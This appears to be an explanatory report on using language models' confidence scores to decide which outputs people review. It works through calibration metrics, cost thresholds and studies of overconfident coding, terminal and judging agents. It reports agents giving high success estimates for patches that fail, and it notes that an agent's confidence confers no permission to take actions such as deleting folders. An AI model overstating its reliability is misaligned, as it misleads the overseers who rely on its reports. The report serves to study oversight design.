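# Model confidence as one input to human review decisions

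## What does a model's confidence measure, and how can a review process use it?

Model confidence is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a model's output is to be correct. If a content filter labels a post as hateful with confidence 0.90, about nine in ten labels with that score should be correct. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier published a formula for scoring probabilities in weather forecasts, which researchers still use on language models.

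An organisation's models can produce far more output than its staff can read, so a model's confidence score can help to choose which outputs people review. The score can also be shown to reviewers while they decide, or used by the system to close cases without human review. Whether these uses are sensible depends first on how the score is produced.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 give 0.684. Long answers get low probabilities simply because they have more tokens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th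 root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.88 in this example.

Token probabilities need only a single run of the model, but they measure how likely a particular wording is, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which share one meaning and split the probability between them. The problem is smaller when the output is a single label. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi et al., 2026) studied when to pass a model's content-moderation decisions to people. Its models had to reply with a single digit (0 for no, 1 for yes, or one of two others for inconclusive cases), so the probability of the digit was also the probability of the label.

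A simpler method is to ask the model for a percentage. This works with any model, including commercial ones that do not expose their token probabilities, but the percentage is generated text and depends on how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. The three formats ranked the questions in quite different orders, which suggests that they do not measure the same thing. The rank correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Under that scoring, passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is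 below two-thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent, but anyone who relies on a stated percentage should at least check whether it stays similar when the prompt changes.

One can also run the model several times on the same input, with some randomness, and calculate the share of runs that reach the most common answer. If 41 of 50 runs agree, confidence is 0.82. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this with a fact-checking model that searched the web and judged whether a sentence was accurate. Each additional run requires more computation, and a small number of runs gives a coarse scale (two runs can yield only 0.5 or 1). Free-text answers also have to be grouped by meaning before they can be counted. Grouping is harder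 still for an agent, meaning a model that acts through other software. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical commands may have different effects if something has changed in between. Agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer, which doesn't establish that the answer is correct. A model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it in all 50 runs and score 1.0.

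The remaining source is a separate model trained to predict the first model's errors. Bachar and colleagues trained theirs on the token probabilities, the stated confidence and the "inconclusive" digits, along with a record of which past decisions had been right. Training requires cases with known answers, and their study typically used about 800 for videos and about 3,500 for text. A variant called a probe uses the first model's internal activations instead of its output.

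It is not always obvious what such a predictor has learned. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether repeated answers would disagree, rather than whether an answer was wrong. In nine of eleven tests on factual questions, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question matched or beat the probe at the layer where the probe first became informative. A predictor that only recognises hard-looking questions can still help a review team, but it will probably fail when the hard questions start to look different.

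The four sources can give different confidence levels for the same answer, so a cut-off tuned for one has no particular meaning for another.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 800 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 760 of those are correct. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.60, and 120 of those are correct. The model is calibrated because its confidence equals its accuracy in each group. In total, 880 answers are correct and 120 are wrong.

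A second model might also get 880 answers right but assign a confidence of 0.88 to every answer. It is calibrated too, since 88% of its answers are correct. But its confidence is useless for choosing what to review, because it is the same for every answer. The model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. Both models have an ECE of 0. If the first model had reported 0.99 and 0.80 instead of 0.95 and 0.60, the gaps would be 0.04 and 0.20, and its ECE would be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.072. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. On one set of 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that a probe's ECE was 0.050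 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counted as half. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) is among the papers that state this convention for ties. The example has 880 × 120 = 105,600 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. In 760 × 80 = 60,800 of them, the correct answer has 0.95 and the wrong one 0.60. Another 40,000 are ties, and in the remaining 4,800 the wrong answer ranks higher. AUROC is therefore (60,800 + 20,000) / 105,600, or 0.765. For the constant model every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Inflating the two confidence levels to 0.99 and 0.80 doesn't change AUROC, because the order stays the same.

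The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In the first model, each correct answer at 0.95 contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one contributes 0.95² = 0.9025. At 0.60, the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36. These add up to 86 over all 1,000 answers, for a score of 0.086. The constant model scores 0.106. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the difference of about 0.02 comes entirely from what forecasters call resolution, the degree to which groups with different confidence differ in accuracy.

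| | 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.88 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.072 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.086 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| Errors among the 200 answers chosen for review | 80 | 80 | 24 on average |

Someone who compared these models on ECE alone would pick the constant one over the inflated one, and would find 24 errors in 200 reviews instead of 80. The inflated scores would still mislead reviewers, who would see 0.80 next to answers from a group that is right 60% of the time.

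Stated confidence can behave much like the constant model in real data. On the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068, with ten bins), largely because it stayed near the average accuracy. It also had half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Training can have a similar effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a method that rewards a low squared error between stated confidence and correctness. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve.

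Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Their review was illustrative, and they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. An organisation that wants to use confidence will mostly have to measure calibration on its own work.

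### Four uses in a review process

The first use of confidence is routing, which means deciding which cases go to a person, which get extra review and which the system closes automatically. In the running example, if people review the 200 answers at 0.60, they read 80 of the 120 errors, or one error for every 2.5 answers. The other 40 errors are among the confident answers, where one in 20 is wrong. Confidence can also guide review when no case is closed automatically. For instance, every case could get one reviewer and the uncertain ones could get two.

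A review process can also show the model's confidence to the reviewer, as a number or a coloured band beside the output. Or it can combine the model's stated percentage with other signals in a single score, as in the system of Bachar and colleagues, where the weights are based on past errors. The outcome then also depends on the reviewer's judgement in the first case and on the other signals in the second.

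The fourth use is to close cases without human review, by accepting any output above a threshold. This is the only use in which confidence decides the outcome by design, because nothing else could have changed the result for that case. The same threshold often serves both the first and fourth uses, which makes it easy to describe a policy of automatic closure as a policy about where to send reviewers. The triage measures in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) make the automatic closure explicit. If the 800 confident answers in the example go out unread, 80% of cases close automatically, with 95% accuracy, and a third of all errors escape review.

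The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues combined several of these uses. Their model rated 1,918 sentences with 87.7% accuracy. They then used the majority verdict of human raters for the 280 sentences where agreement was 0.62 or lower and kept the model's rating for the other 1,638, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. In later experiments on the low-confidence sentences, some raters also saw the model's verdict and its confidence.

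The reported accuracies imply that the model made about 236 errors, about 111 of them among the 280 sentences sent to people and about 125 among the rest. Human review of 15% of the cases therefore included a little under half of the errors. Sending an error to people also does not guarantee that they will correct it. Without assistance, the human majority was right on 71.3% of those 280 sentences, compared with 60.5% for the model.

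### What confidence leaves out

Calibration is a property of a group of cases, and the mix of cases can change. Suppose the 800 answers at 0.95 came from 700 typed forms, with 686 correct, and 100 handwritten ones, with 74 correct. In total, 760 answers are correct, or 95%, so the calibration looks perfect. If handwritten forms later make up half of the group, accuracy falls to 86%, while the reported confidence may well stay at 0.95. Detecting this requires a separate signal, such as a check on whether the input resembles the data used to measure calibration.

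An agent's confidence can refer to a single step or to the whole task, and confidence in the task can't be calculated by just multiplying the confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin flip. Multiplying gives 0.25, but the task's actual chance of success is 0.5 if both steps need heads, and 0 if one needs heads and the other tails.

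Even an exact probability of error doesn't measure how harmful the error would be. Suppose a model answers a question about a shop's opening hours with confidence 0.60 and a question about a drug dose with confidence 0.95. If the mistakes would cost €20 and €10,000, the expected losses are €8 and €500, so a process that reviews only the less confident answer misses the one with the larger expected loss. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed error for every item, but they acknowledge that in practice the costs vary with severity. It also matters whether a person could still remedy the error. An agent may be as likely to fail when sending an email as when running a search, but the email is harder to remedy because it can't easily be taken back, while the search can be repeated.

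Confidence also doesn't measure whether the policy is right. In moderation, "correct" usually means that the output matches the label people would assign under the written guidelines, so a model can apply a bad guideline with confidence 0.99 and be correct by that standard every time. The two "inconclusive" digits in the study by Bachar and colleagues help with part of this problem. One marks missing evidence, which sends the case to a senior reviewer, and the other marks a gap in the policy, which prompts a revision of the guidelines. A guideline that is clear but mistaken would trigger neither.

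Permission is also separate from confidence. An agent may be almost certain, and right, that a command will delete the folder it has identified, but still have no authority to delete it. That authority comes from the folder's owner or the organisation's rules, and more accurate predictions do not give it to the agent. For actions like this, an organisation can adopt a fixed review rule, which sends all cases of a given type to a person regardless of the model's confidence.

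## How well does a language model's confidence predict its mistakes?

A language model's confidence predicts its mistakes fairly well when the model chooses between a few labels and has the relevant evidence. It is a much worse predictor when an agent has worked through dozens of steps on a software problem and then estimates whether the result is correct. Reviewers would benefit most from a good estimate in the software case, because reading finished code takes far longer than checking a label.

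### Coding agents

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro is a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. An attempt succeeds if the changed code passes the task's tests. For each model, one agent attempted the task and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success.

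The estimating agent made estimates at three stages. Before the attempt, it had the task description and could read the existing code but not run it. During the attempt, it saw the steps taken so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the total. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). One variant of this last stage added an instruction to look for bugs before giving a number.

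| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |
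| ECE after the attempt | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. All three models were heavily overconfident. Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3.

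The AUROC values show that failed patches mostly didn't get lower confidence than correct ones. If they had, overconfidence alone would not matter much for routing. Every interval but one includes 0.5, so the data are compatible with no discrimination, but also with a moderate amount. A sample of 100 tasks with 22 to 35 successes is too small to tell which is true.

For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the attempt than for those made after it, even though the estimating agent had less information beforehand. The differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy patch makes the result look more plausible than it is. On one task for the web browser qutebrowser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt, because it had no way to look up the exact name of a setting. After seeing the patch, it estimated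 82%, but the patch failed.

Estimates made during the attempt fell as the work went on, but Claude's fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Its mean estimate dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, and the drop was slightly larger in successful attempts (46 percentage points) than in failed ones (38). A rule that called a person whenever Claude's confidence fell would therefore interrupt good and bad attempts about equally often. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC of 0.64 from the halfway point on.

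### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

Asking the models to look for bugs lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for all three. On a task for the book catalogue OpenLibrary, the agent given the ordinary prompt estimated an 85% chance that a plausible one-line addition would work. With the bug-finding prompt, the agent read further, found that another function would drop the new field from the output, and gave 25% for the patch, which did fail. The bug-finding prompt cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary prompt.

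A lower ECE doesn't show that the estimates have become better at picking out bad patches, however. Suppose the new prompt simply takes 0.12 off every estimate. GPT-5.2-Codex's mean falls from 0.73 to 0.61, which is closer to the true rate of 0.35, so calibration improves. But AUROC depends only on which of two estimates is higher, and subtracting the same amount from both never changes that. Someone who reads the 20 patches with the lowest estimates would read the same 20 as before. (If a model were underconfident, the same subtraction would make calibration worse.)

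Discrimination improves only if the estimates fall further for wrong patches than for correct ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 0.12 on wrong patches and 0.11 on correct ones, so nearly all of the gain came from a uniform shift. The drops were 0.18 and 0.05 for Gemini, and 0.16 and 0.08 for Claude. AUROC therefore rose for both, but the difference between the drops is not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The prompt is probably worth trying where patches take a lot of work to review, as long as someone checks whether it changes how the estimates rank them.

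### Terminal, shopping and household tasks

Overconfidence also appears in agents that work through a computer's command line. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to estimate their chance of success from the task description alone, then ran each model up to 32 times per task. On average, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its chance by 13 percentage points on the easier of two benchmarks and 15 points on the harder one. The two small models overestimated by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave an estimate of 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

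GLM-5.2's gap between confidence and success rate is much smaller than the 34 to 55 points in the coding study, but the two results are hard to compare. GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the easier tasks, so its average estimate could be at most 27 points too high. The best systems now solve 87.4% of the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, so even a system that estimated a 99% chance of success on every task would be less than 12 points overconfident. A newer model can therefore look better calibrated just because it fails less often.

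A fairer comparison is with a constant forecast that gives every task the model's average success rate. If that rate is p, the constant forecast has a Brier score of p(1 − p). For GLM-5.2 on the easier benchmark this is 0.728 × 0.272, or 0.20, and its actual score was 0.21. Tmax-9B scored 0.30 against 0.25 for the constant, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.40 against 0.24. In all three cases, the constant forecast was at least as accurate as the model's own estimates. The estimates may still rank tasks to some extent by how likely the model is to succeed, but Suvarna and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would measure this.

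Better evidence on ranking comes from agents that shop and do household chores in simulation. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five models with three prompts that ask for confidence at every step. With GPT-5.1, confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.90 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 0.85 to 0.95 on ALFWorld, a text-based household. But the model's average confidence was far too high, with an ECE of 0.24 to 0.66 across the prompts and benchmarks. With the simplest prompt on WebShop, AUROC was 0.86 and ECE was 0.48. Matsnev concludes that such scores can rank cases but cannot serve as probabilities without recalibration.

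Even the ranking doesn't hold everywhere. On REAL, which contains working copies of real websites, GPT-5.1's AUROC was 0.42, 0.71 or 0.73, depending on the prompt. Some other models succeeded too rarely on REAL for their results to mean much (DeepSeek-v3.2-exp finished about 2% of the tasks with two of the prompts). When Matsnev removed details such as colour from half of the WebShop requests, GPT-5.1's AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 across the same three prompts.

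A high AUROC may also have little to do with confidence. Failed ALFWorld runs take more steps than successful ones, so a score that multiplies the confidence levels of all steps can separate the two by length alone. With GPT-5.1, that score had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the confidence levels with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99, better than the model's own confidence. The effect was weaker on WebShop and small on REAL. Tests of confidence signals on agents should include the step count as a baseline, since it is easy to compute.

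### Short answers and verdicts

Models' confidence predicts their mistakes better on questions with short answers. On the 842 factual questions from Ghosh and colleagues in the previous section, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers both had better Brier scores than the 0.20 a constant forecast would get, although the models were small. GLM-5.2's estimates on terminal tasks were no better than a constant forecast for those tasks. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the model was right on about 92% of the sentences where its runs mostly agreed and on 60.5% of the others.

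One plausible reason is that a short question has few candidate answers, and a model that doesn't know the right one spreads its probability over several of them. By contrast, whether a patch works depends on details the agent may never have looked at, and the patch may not show that the agent missed them.

Verdicts on other models' output resemble short answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed label and no text, with fourteen language models used as judges, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. JEV's confidence is the probability of the label it chose, while the language models wrote their probabilities as part of their answers.

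On 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers, the AUROC of confidence was 0.89 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.88 for JEV. On 3,000 answers from HaluEval, which the models checked against supplied evidence, the AUROC was 0.83 for both. These scores are far higher than those for coding agents, and the samples are much larger.

A model with a high AUROC can still make confident mistakes. On RewardBench, GPT-6 Astra was wrong only 3.5% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9, but these mistakes made up 41% of all its errors. The share was 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21% for JEV.

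Li and colleagues also found three conditions under which JEV's confidence detects errors less well:

- **The verdict has to be worked out.** JudgeBench contains pairs on mathematics, code, logic and expert knowledge, where the judge often has to solve the problem itself. JEV's AUROC there was 0.75, while GPT-6 Astra's was 0.91.
- **The wrong answer is better presented.** On pairs from RM-Bench with the same writing style, JEV's AUROC was 0.84. It fell to 0.76 when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Among verdicts with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, the error rate was 17% for these pairs and 5% for pairs with matching styles.
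- **There is nothing to check against.** When JEV looked for false claims in general prose without a reference text, it was right 53.5% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.50. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were almost as inaccurate and even more confident.

The weakness with elaborate answers is the most worrying for review, because a hurried person is also likely to accept a persuasive wrong answer. Stronger models may be less vulnerable. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy hardly changed with style (91.8% when the answers' styles matched and 90.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate), although this result concerns its accuracy rather than its confidence.

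Some apparent confident errors are mistakes in the labels. In a sample of 240 HaluEval answers, a member of the research team rechecked those that JEV or GPT-6 Astra had misjudged according to the labels, without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. For 24 of the 26 answers that both models had supposedly misjudged, the evidence did not support the original label. GPT-6 Astra had a worse Brier score than JEV on all 3,000 answers with the original labels, but a better one on the sample of 240 with the corrected labels. An organisation that measures calibration against its own past decisions will have the same problem, so it should recheck a sample of confident errors before attributing them to the model.

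### Recalibration on labelled cases

If a model's confidence is wrong in a consistent way, labelled cases can be used to correct it. In the previous section's example, this means replacing the inflated scores of 0.99 and 0.80 with the two groups' measured accuracies, 0.95 and 0.60.

Confidence scores take many values, so people usually calibrate them by fitting a curve. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Temperature scaling has one parameter, T, and for two labels it divides the log-odds of the confidence by T. With T = 2.15, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.80, and with T = 0.65 it becomes 0.99.

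These curves normally rise from left to right, so they keep cases in the same order of confidence and leave AUROC unchanged. In the coding study, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, much lower than the 0.30 from the bug-finding prompt. But the ordinary estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58. A curve fitted to such a weak signal will put most patches near the average of 35%, which is well calibrated but gives a reviewer little reason to open one patch before another.

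Fitting a separate recalibration curve for each type of case can change how cases of different types rank against each other. In the earlier example, where all the forms had a confidence of 0.95, separate recalibration would give typed forms 0.98 and handwritten forms 0.74, which would move the handwritten forms to the front of the review queue. The improvement comes from using an additional signal, the type of form.

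Recalibration can also do harm if there are too few labels. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for JEV on each benchmark and tested it on other cases from the same benchmark. Log loss, a score that penalizes confident errors heavily and is better when lower, improved from 0.50 to 0.30 on HaluEval. It worsened from 0.19 to 0.22 on RewardBench and from 0.45 to 0.48 on JudgeBench, where the fits used only 64 and 32 pairs, respectively. The temperatures ranged from 0.65 for RewardBench to 4.45 for HaluEval, so using one benchmark's correction on the other would have moved the confidence scores in the wrong direction. Anyone who recalibrates should set aside some labelled cases to check that the new scores are better.

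### Training with a reward for accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers in the first place. The Brier score is suitable as a training signal because a model minimises its expected loss by stating the true probability. Suppose a task has a chance p of success and the model states c. With probability p the attempt succeeds and the loss is (1 − c)². With probability 1 − p it fails and the loss is c². The expected loss is

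p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the loss is lowest when c = p. If p is 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.21, while stating 0.9 gives 0.57. Another plausible penalty, the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, doesn't work this way. Its expected loss is p + (1 − 2p)c. At p = 0.3 this is 0.3 + 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 0, so training would push the model to state 0 for every task more likely to fail than to succeed.

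The reward can't supply information that the model lacks. If a model can't distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, its best strategy is to state its average success rate every time. That would explain results like Wang and colleagues' in the previous section, where training lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied such a reward to agents, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, mainly in the ALFWorld environment. At every step, the agent wrote its next action and an estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the reward compared each estimate with the outcome of that attempt. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, each with an added term that affected how widely the estimates spread, and a control that rewarded only the correct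 format.

Training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this improvement came from learning the average success rate across steps. Failed attempts are long, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agents' mean confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. A constant forecast of 0.057 would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best did somewhat better than the constant forecast and the worst did no better.

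Discrimination also improved, but by less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the control. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training. The share of tasks the agents solved stayed at about 20%.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines: recognising which tasks the agent tends to fail, and noticing when one attempt at a task is going worse than another. On ALFWorld, the gain came from recognising hard tasks, with no detectable gain in telling attempts apart. On TextWorld, another set of text-based games, the agent got better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but this gain disappeared over the full run. This kind of training could help reviewers decide which tasks a person should take on from the start, but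 it is much less helpful for deciding whether a finished attempt needs checking.

The experiment also had only one training run for each version of the reward, and its results on the live WebShop environment were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded. A 14-billion-parameter model improved too, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.73. It is unknown whether the method would help a current frontier model on real office or coding work.

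### Which tasks give a usable signal?

The table below compares Brier scores with those of a constant forecast. The results come from Li and colleagues for the judging tasks, Kaddour and colleagues for code repair, and Suvarna and colleagues for terminal tasks. Li and colleagues add up the squared errors for both labels, so their scores are halved here to match the definition in the previous section.

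| Task and model | Accuracy or success rate | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two answers (RewardBench), GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 0.89 | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| Hard pairs (JudgeBench), GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 0.91 | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| Hard pairs (JudgeBench), JEV | 78.6% | 0.75 | 0.149 | 0.168 |
| Prose without a reference text, JEV | 53.5% | 0.50 | 0.411 | 0.249 |
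| Terminal tasks, before the attempt, GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | not reported | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Code repair, after the attempt, GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Code repair, after looking for bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

A model's confidence is usable for factual questions, for checking claims against supplied evidence and for choosing between two answers, provided that someone has measured how well it predicts mistakes on similar cases. For shopping and household agents, confidence can rank runs by likely success, but the values are far too high, and the number of steps may rank runs just as well. An agent's assessment of its own patch is too unreliable to decide which patches can go unread. When a model judges prose without a reference text, its confidence doesn't help choose what to review.

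The figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that a strong recent model's confidence can be a good signal of its mistakes, even on hard verdicts. But these figures cover only its work as a judge. Its confidence in its own patches may be less reliable, given the coding results for earlier models.

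## When should confidence decide which cases a person reviews?

A confidence threshold is a sensible way to choose cases for review if errors do moderate harm that can be roughly estimated and reviewers are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. The best threshold then depends mainly on how the resources needed for a review compare with the harm from an error. A fixed review rule is safer when an error could do severe or permanent harm, or when an action needs someone's permission.

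### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a review costs €5 in staff time and an uncorrected error costs €50. An answer with confidence p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so accepting it unread costs €50 × (1 − p) on average. A reviewer who always finds the right answer costs €5 and leaves no errors. Review is therefore cheaper when 50(1 − p) > 5, which means p < 0.90. For a review cost R and an error cost E, the threshold is

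1 − R/E.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate* that this threshold has the lowest expected cost when confidence is calibrated. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs, not on their absolute sizes. With the ratio of 0.64 that Bachar and colleagues used for content moderation, a perfect reviewer would see only decisions with confidence below 0.36.

The example in the first section had 800 answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which 40 were wrong, and 200 answers with a confidence of 0.60, of which 80 were wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, people review the 200 answers below it for €1,000, and the 40 errors among the other 800 cost €2,000. The total is €3,000, compared with €6,000 for no review and €5,000 for reviewing everything.

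Poor calibration raises the cost only if it moves cases across the threshold. If an error costs €200, the threshold is 0.975, so people should read all 1,000 answers, for €5,000. If the model gave 800 of them a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.95, those 800 would go out unread and the total cost would rise to €9,000. At €50 per error, the same inflation does no harm, because the threshold of 0.90 still separates the two groups. A constant bias effectively moves the threshold. If every confidence score is 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.90 works like one of 0.85.

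### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer ignores the model's answer, decides from scratch and is right with probability h. A review then costs R plus (1 − h)E for the reviewer's own errors. This is less than the cost of accepting the model's answer when

p < h − R/E.

If the reviewer is right 95% of the time (h = 0.95) and the costs stay the same, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. In the example, reviewing the 200 uncertain answers reduces their errors from 80 to 10. Reviewing the other 800 would cost another €4,000 without reducing errors, because the model is also right 95% of the time on those answers. If h were 0.70, the threshold would be 0.60, and the uncertain answers would barely be worth reviewing. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people were about 11 percentage points more accurate than the model on the sentences they received, so by this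 rule the reviews were worthwhile only if a human verdict cost less than about 11% of the cost of an error.

Many reviewers check the model's answer instead of starting again. Their value depends on s, the share of wrong answers they correct, and f, the share of right answers they spoil. Review is worthwhile when s(1 − p) − fp > R/E, which can be rearranged to

p < (s − R/E) / (s + f).

A perfect reviewer has s = 1 and f = 0. Setting s = h and f = 1 − h gives the rule for someone who decides from scratch. The table shows the thresholds for three reviewers when a review costs €5.

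| Reviewer | Error costs €50 | Error costs €500 | Error costs €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Decides from scratch, right 95% of the time | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.949 |
| Checks, corrects 80% of errors and spoils 1% of right answers | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.986 |

A reviewer who answers independently and is right 95% of the time can't improve on answers that are already 95% right, however serious the errors are. On the 800 confident answers, the checker would correct 32 of the 40 errors and introduce about 8 new ones, leaving about 16. Checking may therefore work better than an independent second opinion for confident answers.

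Few organisations know their s and f. An organisation can estimate both by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary workload. The rates depend on what reviewers see, because a high confidence score next to a wrong answer may make them less likely to correct it.

### Cases that people find hard too

The formulas above use a single value of h, but people's accuracy varies between cases, and cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Suppose a model reads a faded receipt with confidence 0.55, and reviewers are right about such receipts 60% of the time. The model reads a clear receipt in an unusual format with confidence 0.75, and reviewers are right about those 98% of the time. With the original costs, reviewing the faded receipt reduces the expected cost of errors by €2.50, which is less than the €5 cost of the review. Reviewing the clear one reduces it by €11.50.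 A queue that puts the lowest confidence first would start with the faded receipt, although it would be better to ask the customer for another copy.

Researchers first approached this problem through selective prediction and later through learning to defer. In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when its confidence is low, and researchers judge it by the share of cases it answers and its error rate on them. In the example with a threshold of 0.90, these are 80% and 5%. Neither figure depends on what happens to the declined cases. Learning to defer also considers the person who will receive those cases. It uses records of people's past decisions to train a system that sends a case to a person when that person is likely to do better than the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trace selective prediction in neural networks to a 2017 paper by Geifman and El-Yaniv, and learning to defer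 to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

Learning to defer suits the receipts better than a single threshold, but it needs more data because the organisation must have human decisions on cases that the model would otherwise have closed. The estimates may also become outdated when staff change.

### Limited review time

If reviewers can't read every case below the threshold, they should start with the cases where review saves the most money per minute. A review that saves €40 and takes 20 minutes is worth €2 a minute, while one that saves €15 and takes 5 minutes is worth €3 a minute. Starting with the lowest-confidence cases is right only if errors cost the same, reviews take the same time and reviewers are equally accurate across all cases.

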